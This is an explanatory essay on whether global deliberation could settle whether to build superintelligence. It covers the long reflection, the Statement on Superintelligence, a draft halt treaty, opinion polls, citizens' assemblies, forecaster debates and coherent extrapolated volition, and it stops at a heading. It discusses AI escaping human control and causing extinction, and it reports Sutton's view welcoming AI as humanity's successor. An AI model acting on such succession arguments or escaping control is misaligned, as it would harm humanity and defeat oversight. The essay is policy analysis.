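# Whether global deliberation could ever reach a verdict on building superintelligence

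## What a verdict on superintelligence would have to be

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies intend to. A wide range of scientists, politicians and religious leaders want them to hold off. Most of these critics still want people to keep using and improving tool AI, meaning AI that its makers restrict to narrow or non-agentic uses and that has no open-ended goals of its own. This includes a program that predicts the shape of a protein, but not a system that picks its own projects and pursues them for months without instruction.

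This leads to a proposal to build only AI tools for now and let humanity decide together whether to build superintelligence. That would keep many of the near-term benefits of AI and postpone a step that may be irreversible. It also assumes that eight billion people can reach a decision by deliberating.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists cyberattacks, new biological weapons and mass surveillance among the harms that AI could do while remaining a tool. Scher and colleagues draw their line at systems able to disempower people permanently, because they think such systems would plausibly lead to extinction, whereas humanity could probably survive the harms done by tools.

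### The long reflection

The best-known version of a long pause for thought before an irreversible step comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who call it the long reflection. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a three-phase strategy for humanity. People would first reach "existential security", meaning that the risk of extinction, or of anything else that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. They would then work out what kind of future they want, and only after that build it.

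The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) transcribes a passage in which Ord's aim for the middle phase is a "final answer" to the question of which future is best. The answer may be the moral truth, if there is one. Failing that, it may be whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot settle some disputes, the task becomes finding the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In a note, he considers deals in which rival worldviews share out the galaxies.

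MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery. He expects that people today hold views their descendants will find just as abominable. In two 2018 interviews, excerpted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he argued that humanity should therefore look for its moral mistakes before it spreads them to the stars. He hoped for a goal that people with very different values could all support.

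Nobody has calculated how long this deliberation would take. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, lists guesses from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. In one of the 2018 interviews, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The comparison depends on how long civilisation lasts. If it lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

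Both philosophers place the reflection after the danger has passed. MacAskill's reflectors have already cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing, and they have vastly more intelligence available than anyone has now. When his interviewer suggested that the technical problem of controlling AI and the problems of global coordination would come first, he agreed: "then comes the million years of philosophy". A deliberation about whether to build superintelligence at all would share the purpose of the long reflection, but it would have to take place earlier, while the risks were still present and without that added intelligence. Ord also did not intend the idea as a case for stopping. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about his book, he said it was extremely difficult in practice for humanity to go slow on technology, since other countries would run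 ahead of any that held back, and he advised against trying.

Neither of them has given a rule for when the reflection is over. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, asked Ord whether the process would look like ordinary politics. He conceded that political debate falls far short of what he has in mind, which is a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept. Asked what happens if people's values can't be reconciled, he said the aim is then the best compromise they can achieve. He said the reflection would be "as long as it needs to be", but not who would declare it finished.

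MacAskill has since become less committed to the long reflection. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, where he works, he describes it as one proposal among others for a society on track towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. Speaking to Wiblin (2026) in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he took the US Constitutional Convention as a model because it locked in a way of deliberating and left the outcomes open. He has not settled when the major decisions should be made or by what process. Critics object that reaching safety would itself require many of the irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to examine first.

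### The Statement on Superintelligence

Five years after Ord's book, the demand to wait became a public campaign. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported for the Associated Press that a mixed group of public figures called for a ban on 22 October 2025. They signed the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must give its "strong" support, or "buy-in".

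The words "not lifted before" make each condition necessary for lifting the prohibition, so a sceptical public could keep it in place even if every scientist were satisfied. The two conditions together are not sufficient, because the sentence does not require anyone to lift the ban once they are met. It also sets no date and does not specify who would certify that the conditions hold.

Even the definition of what would be prohibited differs slightly between documents. The context paragraph above the Statement describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The wording in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is "most". A ban with the press release's wording would begin to apply sooner.

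More than 700 people had signed the Statement at its launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*, and the counter on the Statement's site has since passed 71,000. The early signatories Hardin lists include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, from the American right; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, also signed, as did the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, two evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. With the Statement, the institute published a US poll in which a majority supported waiting.

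The people closest to building superintelligence did not sign. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk as non-signatories, along with David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

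Those who did sign do not all want the same outcome. In Hardin's release, Bengio talks of what science must settle to advance "safely" towards superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue it. Russell describes the text as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". They can all support the same text while its conditions remain unmet. If scientists ever reached the consensus that Bengio hopes for, Harari and Fry would have no obvious reason to welcome the result.

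### Four options

The world has four options: build superintelligence now, delay it for a fixed term, permit it once stated conditions are met, or never build it.

Building superintelligence now means letting developers proceed as fast as they can, without waiting for anyone's further consent. This option leaves open who builds it. The rival plans that Scher and colleagues reject include one country racing ahead while slowing its opponents, and a single project run jointly by the world's governments. Either could produce superintelligence at the earliest feasible date. Building now commits everyone to living with the result, and there may be no second attempt if control fails.

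A delay commits everyone able to build superintelligence to stop until a given date, after which they may start again unless somebody decides otherwise. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* traces such appeals back to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month delay in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A newer campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". That is close to a delay, but it has no end date, and supporters of several options could sign it.

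Under conditional permission, a halt ends when a test is passed rather than on a set date. The Statement is a proposal of this kind, and Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that shows how it might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer carries out during training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about half a million dollars' worth, outside monitored facilities. People could go on using existing AI. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades. The world would therefore be committed to inspections for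 an unknown length of time, and somebody would have to judge when the test had been passed. If the conditions turned out to be impossible to meet, the halt would become a permanent ban, even though nobody had chosen one.

Never building superintelligence commits the world to enforcing a prohibition for as long as anyone has the means to break it, and to giving up whatever superintelligence might have brought, though later generations could still repeal the ban. The main asymmetry among the four is that a world that waits can build later, while a world that has built may be unable to go back. Waiting also does harm, and some of it is irreversible, such as the deaths of patients whose diseases a superintelligence might have cured. Scher and colleagues accept that their own treaty would forgo beneficial uses of AI, give up America's lead and open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think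 racing is worse.

### Four tests

A verdict is a choice among these options, made by a procedure recognised as settling the question. It must bind those able to build superintelligence. Four tests distinguish a verdict from things that resemble one.

1. It chooses an option. A joint appeal for caution that suits both the friends of a short delay and the friends of a permanent ban has chosen nothing.
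2. It comes from a procedure that those concerned recognise as deciding the matter. An opinion poll may find the same majority as a referendum and still settle nothing.
3. It binds those who could build, including the ones who argued for another option.
4. An observer can tell it apart from the mere passing of time. There is an act, with a date, but for which events would have gone differently.

The passing of time needs its own test because every choice has a default, which is what happens if no one decides. Political scientists also call this the reversion point. A failure to decide that leaves the default in force is a non-decision. If companies are free to build superintelligence, and governments talk until a company succeeds, the world gets superintelligence without having chosen it. If a treaty instead forbids superintelligence until humanity has finished deliberating, the deliberation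 could take MacAskill's 10,000 years. Without anyone having voted for a permanent ban, the effect would be the same as one for everyone now alive and for about four hundred generations after them.

Britain's departure from the European Union illustrates these tests. On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of voters chose to leave. They had picked an option, though a loose one, since the result ruled out staying but left open what relationship with the EU would follow. As for procedure, the referendum law did not oblige the government to act on the result, and in January 2017 the Supreme Court held that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could give notice of leaving. Parliament passed one that March. The courts and the government then both accepted the decision's authority, and it bound the government, which had to carry it out.

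The deadline was harder to rule out as the cause of Britain's departure. Under Article 50 of the EU's founding treaty, a country that has given notice leaves after two years, with or without an agreement, unless it and all the other members extend the period. In early 2019 the House of Commons rejected the negotiated terms three times, voted against leaving without terms, and found no majority for any alternative. Without an extension, Britain would have left with no agreement, even though the Commons had just voted against that. The EU granted more time. After an election in December 2019, Parliament approved revised terms in January 2020, and Britain left at the end of that month on terms that can be traced to a vote.

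A single state could carry out Brexit, but the developers able to build superintelligence work in several countries, and others are catching up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. By these estimates, a decision that bound only the current leaders would cause only a short delay.

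### Where things stand in December 2026

AI has come a long way towards superintelligence but has not reached it. The strongest systems have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

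In September 2026, heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response, urged immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. The same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this and asked for practical solutions. Neither call binds developers, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a treaty like theirs does not yet exist. No global prohibition on superintelligence is in force, so by default those who can build it may keep trying.

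## What people now want, and how far discussion changes it

Polls suggest that most Americans do not want companies to keep trying to build superintelligence under present conditions. But people in that majority want different things, and its size depends heavily on the question asked. In other countries, pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general, and the answers vary widely between countries.

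### The American polls

The Future of Life Institute released the most detailed poll alongside its Statement in October 2025. Bryson Gillette, a US communications firm, surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and web panel, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as AI that far exceeds the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", and were told that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% then said either that nobody should ever develop such AI or that developers should wait until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable.

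The 64% combines 30% who chose "never" with about 34% who favored conditional permission, and only the 34% matches the Statement's conditional ban. Another 16% would let development continue as things stand, and Bryson Gillette classed 16% as ambiguous. No single answer has a majority. The headline categories don't include a fixed-term delay.

The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), puts support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" at only 5%, counting just the people who want development "as quickly as possible". Roughly 11% more would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which is arguably a fairer description of the status quo. If both groups are counted, support for the status quo is roughly 16%, about three times the summary's figure.

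The same respondents also rated several policies one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause until safety is proven had 64%, so at least 37% supported both. A person can consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but respondents who rate each policy separately don't have to say which they would give up.

Bryson Gillette also tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% were in the "never" or "only once safe" camp, against 49% of those with low scores. But the high scorers were also older and more often had degrees, and 52% of people who work in AI and machine learning supported unrestricted development, so the gap doesn't establish that knowledge makes people cautious.

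In February 2026 the institute commissioned an online poll of 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. This time it tested a proposal very close to the Statement, a ban on superintelligence work until most scientists think it is safe and the public firmly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. The full results, in the institute's *AI Principles* (2026), show that 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat and 24% were not sure.

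The five-point difference from the year before is not evidence of a trend, because the two polls asked different questions of different groups. People also tend to agree with a statement when it is the only one a pollster shows them. And people who want a permanent ban can agree with this sentence, as they can with the Statement itself.

Support crosses party lines. The February poll also asked voters to choose between two visions of AI, one stressing human control and accountability and the other speed and light regulation. The first won 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's. However, it also included protections for children and privacy, so it was easy to like.

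Polls from September 2026 show how much the wording of a question matters. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported 68% support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four choices about what US companies should do. Only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% preferred to slow down. Support for a halt ranged from 30% to 68% within three weeks. Voters asked about the bill could only support or oppose it, while Quinnipiac let people who were merely uneasy choose a slowdown instead.

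Bryson Gillette ran its own survey that same month. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Because the question was about companies building such AI, someone who would accept an international public project could still have answered no.

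*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey of general attitudes to AI by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the survey, 64% called the pace of AI too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China, the main reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

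### China, Europe, India and Africa

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites figures from Stanford's annual AI Index on whether people think AI does more good than harm. Over 85% of those surveyed in China thought so, but under 45% of Americans did. The essay cautions against taking this at face value, because many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and someone who is afraid of being left behind may embrace a new technology as eagerly as someone who likes it.

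Publicly accessible polling on AI from China is relatively rare, according to *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), a forum post that reports one such poll. In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. These students may well go on to run Chinese laboratories and ministries, but their views are a poor guide to those of the wider Chinese public.

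The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, ran the Chinese poll closest to the question of waiting, which was about the open letter of March 2023. *Survey* reports that 27.4% of the Chinese sample supported the letter's proposed pause on training the most powerful systems, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. An American survey at about that time estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause. Yet 90.81% of the Chinese sample wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for every large model used in social services. People in the two countries seem to differ on whether safety requires stopping.

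Some prominent Chinese scientists want to wait. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentator for the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviews Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The interview's appearance in the party's press suggests that it is acceptable to argue for waiting in China, but not that the public agrees.

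Europeans want regulation without being hostile to AI. In YouGov's 2025 *European Political Monthly* surveys, between 55% and 73% of respondents in each of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain said that effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development. Europeans have also grown more positive about AI in daily life. In Ipsos polls cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share who think that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain.

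Unlike those European figures, a British poll from January 2025 concerns superintelligence. YouGov conducted it for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% of the adults questioned favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. As with the Future of Life Institute's polls, the sponsor wanted a particular answer.

Ipsos also surveys India and South Africa, but it asks about products and services that use AI. An Indian shopkeeper who likes a translation app hasn't said whether anyone should build superintelligence. So for most of the world's population, existing surveys measure enthusiasm for tool AI and don't test opinion on the four options.

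### Facts, values and trust

People can oppose superintelligence for unrelated reasons, so evidence that would reassure one opponent might not reassure another. Some disagreements are about facts, especially how likely a catastrophe is. Others are about values, such as what a good future would be and whether it would be acceptable for AI to succeed humanity. People also disagree about whether to trust whoever would build it.

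Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll covered reasons of each kind. Of those polled, 66% considered human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 65% said the same of the concentration of power in its creators' hands, and 61% of the transformation of human society and values. The figures are too close to show clearly which reason matters most to people.

When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Meeting the Statement's scientific condition by proving that superintelligence can be controlled would address the fear that it will escape. But people who fear its owners might find a fully controllable superintelligence more alarming, since it would do whatever the owners wanted.

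Distrust of companies does not extend to every institution. Americans in the 2025 poll preferred that international scientific organisations decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, followed closely by national regulators, with technology companies fourth. In a survey in French-speaking Switzerland, 57% trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies and under 2% for social media companies. Some opposition might therefore fade if a more trusted institution built superhuman AI, even if the estimated risk stayed the same.

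People's values show most clearly in what they hope for. When Bryson Gillette asked about AI that performs as well as human experts, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it. For superhuman AI, the firm changed the benefit to "ending disease, aging, and death", and only 58% called that a good reason, while 22% called it a bad one. Both the technology and the benefit changed, so either or both could explain the drop. Still, about a fifth of Americans apparently do not see ending death as a reason to favour superintelligence, and safety tests will not change their view.

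### The cases for building and for abstaining

People who want to build superintelligence start from how much people suffer without it. Dario Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to bring the dangers of superintelligence to public attention, argued in 2026 that everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose condition is otherwise fatal, and concludes that people alive today might rationally accept a considerable risk of catastrophe. Even so, he favours a short pause near the end of development to make the system safer. His conclusion depends on counting chiefly the interests of existing people, so a reader who gives great weight to the generations that extinction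 would prevent could accept all his facts and still reject the risk.

The other common argument for speed is that mandatory controls slow progress and block useful systems, so safety should come from "strong engineering, real-world monitoring, and fast fixes", in the words of the pro-speed statement in the February 2026 poll. People made aircraft and cars safer this way. The approach depends on surviving the early failures, and critics doubt that people would survive those of superintelligence.

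A few people go further and would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error), has argued that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than fear it. To someone with this view, a future without humans need not be a catastrophe. Better forecasts could not resolve a dispute between Sutton and someone who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself.

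The plainest case for not building superintelligence is that the risk of extinction is too high. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the danger must fall until it is "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". His argument would therefore permit building it if the risk fell far enough. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar warnings from Chinese figures, one of whom expects a long-term risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind".

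Religious arguments can support a ban on superintelligence even if it passed every safety test. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, warns that people who turn to AI in search of something greater than themselves end up enslaved to what they made. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* contrasts Pope Leo's concern for human dignity with Elon Musk's promise that AI will make work optional and money obsolete within ten years. It objects that humans in Musk's future would live like pet labradors while a superintelligence made every meaningful decision, which someone could object to even if that life were safe, comfortable and very long.

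The development-first view doesn't fit neatly into either camp. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy treats the technology mainly as a means to growth, health care and education. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, contrasts a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution with a "data-sovereignty and development-first framing" that she considers more common in Africa and India. A district with no doctor loses more from a year's delay in medical AI than one with a good hospital. But much of what it needs is tool AI, which a ban on superintelligence would still allow. Development becomes an argument against forgoing superintelligence if poor countries need superintelligence to catch up, or if limits on chips, like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, keep them from building ordinary computing capacity.

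### Whether the world's values are converging

The best long-run evidence suggests that people's values are growing less alike worldwide, which weakens one reason to expect that delay would make a common decision easier. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed answers given by 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to the World Values Survey, which repeats the same questions over time. According to the publisher's summary, *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, values have become more different across the world as a whole but more similar within each region. High-income Western countries have moved furthest from the rest.

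The analysis covered 40 questions. *World Value Drift*, a commentary on the study, reports that a single dimension, ranging from an emphasis on individual freedom to an emphasis on obedience to the group, accounted for 65% of the variation. The seven items that diverged most were the importance of obedience in children and the acceptability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. According to *Worldwide divergence of values*, the gap widened because people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas grew steadily more permissive while opinion elsewhere stayed roughly the same.

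Joining a political bloc may draw a country's values towards those of the other members. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, tracked European countries from 1990 to 2014. Formerly communist countries that joined the European Union became more like Western Europe in their values, while a new gap opened between the Union and its eastern neighbours. This is a discouraging precedent because the United States and China, the states best able to build superintelligence, are rivals.

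None of the seven survey items on which answers diverged most concerns AI, and people could agree about superintelligence without agreeing about divorce. The surveys also track societies through ordinary history, not people trying to reason together. They show that forty years of trade, travel and mass media did not produce a shared morality, but they don't show whether idealised reflection would come closer.

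### What structured discussion does

Polls mostly record people's first thoughts. Organisers of deliberative forums recruit a cross-section of the public, brief them, let them question experts and have them talk in small groups. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, and researchers compare them with a control group that did not take part.

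Opinions can change a lot under these conditions. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work legally in the United States fell from 79% before the event to 40% after it.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used the method across borders. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries online to discuss harassment in virtual reality. After the discussion, participants were more willing to let the platform capture video in members-only spaces. Meta ran two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people from several countries in both the West and the Global South. These were about generative AI, but according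 to Landemore they covered topics such as chatbots' transparency, cultural sensitivity and how long companies should keep data. Meta asked the public how it should run its products, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

The forums show that thousands of people can discuss a technical subject across languages and time zones. Landemore would like the AI companies to do this on a far larger scale, using their own models to gather and summarise opinion. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries, within a week, how they use AI and what they hope for from it. But chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and a model that summarises their answers can distort them. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found that some were more secular or individualistic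 than any society on Earth.

A smaller experiment in Switzerland left the agenda more open. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the University of Geneva and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised an assembly in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those volunteered. The organisers then drew 40 by weighted lottery to match the region's mix of ages, sexes, education and politics. Over four days across two weekends, the 40 heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose their own priorities and voted on the final proposals.

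Among questionnaire respondents, 63% had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals deals with whether to build superintelligence. Participants asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, retraining for people who lose their jobs and a task force on cybercrime. They also wanted limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". That is close to a preference for tool AI, but they took no position on any of the four options.

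In an exit survey, 39 of the participants reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than they had held at the start, a statistically significant shift. They had spent four days on the subject at an AI research centre, where one of the centre's professors gave the introductory talk, though they rated the organisers as highly neutral. The result seems at odds with the American finding that people who know more about AI are more cautious about superhuman AI. The Swiss participants may have come to like current AI tools more while staying wary of more advanced systems, or the two groups may have learned different things.

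The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change came closest to a forum for all humanity. Its organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population and recruited one person near each. The members came from 49 countries and included people who had rarely been online. Working with interpreters, they spent 68 hours over 11 weeks discussing how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. The assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that called, among other things, for making severe environmental destruction an international crime. The declaration shows that people chosen by lot from very different societies can agree on a text. But it records only where members ended up, so it is weaker evidence of how far discussion changes people's views than Fishkin's before-and-after figures. The assembly's question also assumed that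 a crisis existed, whereas an assembly on superintelligence would have to debate whether there was one.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, tried to resolve that argument. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, they read each other's arguments, debated online and looked for the evidence that would do most to change their minds. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

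The institute did not attribute this to misunderstanding or lack of effort. The two groups largely agreed about what AI would do by 2030 but differed about the decades after that, because the sceptics expected societies to change slowly and adapt. Their estimates were closer when the institute extended the question to a thousand years and included harms short of extinction, such as a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics' median for this broader risk was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. But even one of the most informative pieces of evidence they could expect by 2030 would have narrowed their 20-point gap over extinction-level risk this century by only about one percentage point.

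Fishkin's voters changed their views far more in a weekend than these forecasters did in two months. One likely reason is that many of the voters had never examined the policies closely, while the forecasters arrived with well-developed views. The forecasting project took place just after the release of GPT-4, and AI has since advanced a great deal, so the same forecasters might give different estimates today.

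The institute asked its participants what would happen, not what anyone should do about it, but their answers bear on that decision. Suppose one member of each group would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction in return for what superintelligence might bring. The member who puts the risk at 0.12% would build it, while the one who puts it at 20% would refuse, even though they share the same values.

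## Whether longer reflection would bring moral views together

Two months of argument barely changed the forecasters' views, but Ord and MacAskill have a much longer period in mind. Their hope rests on idealised reflection, which means thinking with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning. Nobody can think like that, so philosophers use the idea as a standard. If people would agree under those conditions, their present disagreements come from ignorance and haste, and a long enough deliberation might resolve them. If they would still disagree, people will have to reach a verdict on superintelligence without agreeing on values.

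### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to turn idealised reflection into a procedure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that later published Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on that, rather than on anyone's present instructions.

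The process starts from the minds of all living people, including small children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. The AI models each mind and predicts what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up with other people. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he really wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred can never justify killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. Without the hatred, his plan would horrify him, so the AI would not count the killing among his wishes.

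Yudkowsky uses three measures to judge how far to trust a prediction of what a person's improved self would want. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the improved self might want any of several things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as in a person who would complain whether or not they were given a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the improved self's wishes to the person as they are now.

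The AI then acts only where people's improved wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. This differs from a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where the wishes diverge, the AI leaves the options open for people to decide later. If it finds too little agreement, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article for the AI safety reference site Arbital. On reflection, nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

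This procedure cannot settle whether to build superintelligence, because it needs a superintelligence to make the predictions. Arbital recommends it only for a second advanced AI, after a more limited one has removed the immediate danger. People deliberating before superintelligence is built would have only their own minds and tool AI. They would also face the question of how much people would agree on after thinking it through, which Yudkowsky's proposal depends on too.

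### Why reflection might bring people together

People with very different worldviews already value health, prosperity and the freedom to run their own lives. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines the philosopher Michael Smith's defence of moral convergence. Smith reminds sceptics that there is entrenched moral agreement as well as entrenched disagreement.

Many of the remaining disputes are partly about facts. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may care equally about the dying and differ only on whether a new law would lead relatives to pressure patients. Better evidence could settle that dispute, but it might not settle all of them. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, discusses a challenge from John Doris, Stephen Stich, Alexandra Plakias and colleagues, who claim that some moral differences between cultures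 resist the standard ways of explaining disagreement away.

History also gives some reason to expect convergence. Over the last few centuries, most societies have turned against slavery and towards legal equality for women, and most dictatorships now claim to be democracies. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that liberal values spread because people gradually discovered moral truths through intuition. If he is right, longer reflection should uncover more of them. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record makes better sense if no such truths exist.

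Whether a trend towards moral agreement shows where reflection leads depends on why people came to agree. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war, which is little evidence of where free reflection would have led them. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* therefore concludes that a trend towards agreement cannot by itself support the idea of moral truth, and that anyone who appeals to such a trend needs to show how it actually came about. The trend itself is also in doubt, since World Values Survey data show that values have diverged worldwide since 1981.

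AI might help people reflect better than they ever have. Bostrom has compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they barely manage a task that human brains are not suited to. If moral disagreement persists because ethics is too hard for humans, a better reasoner might end it. AI's success in mathematics is a limited precedent, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has an equivalent test for a moral argument.

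### Moorhouse and MacAskill's case against convergence

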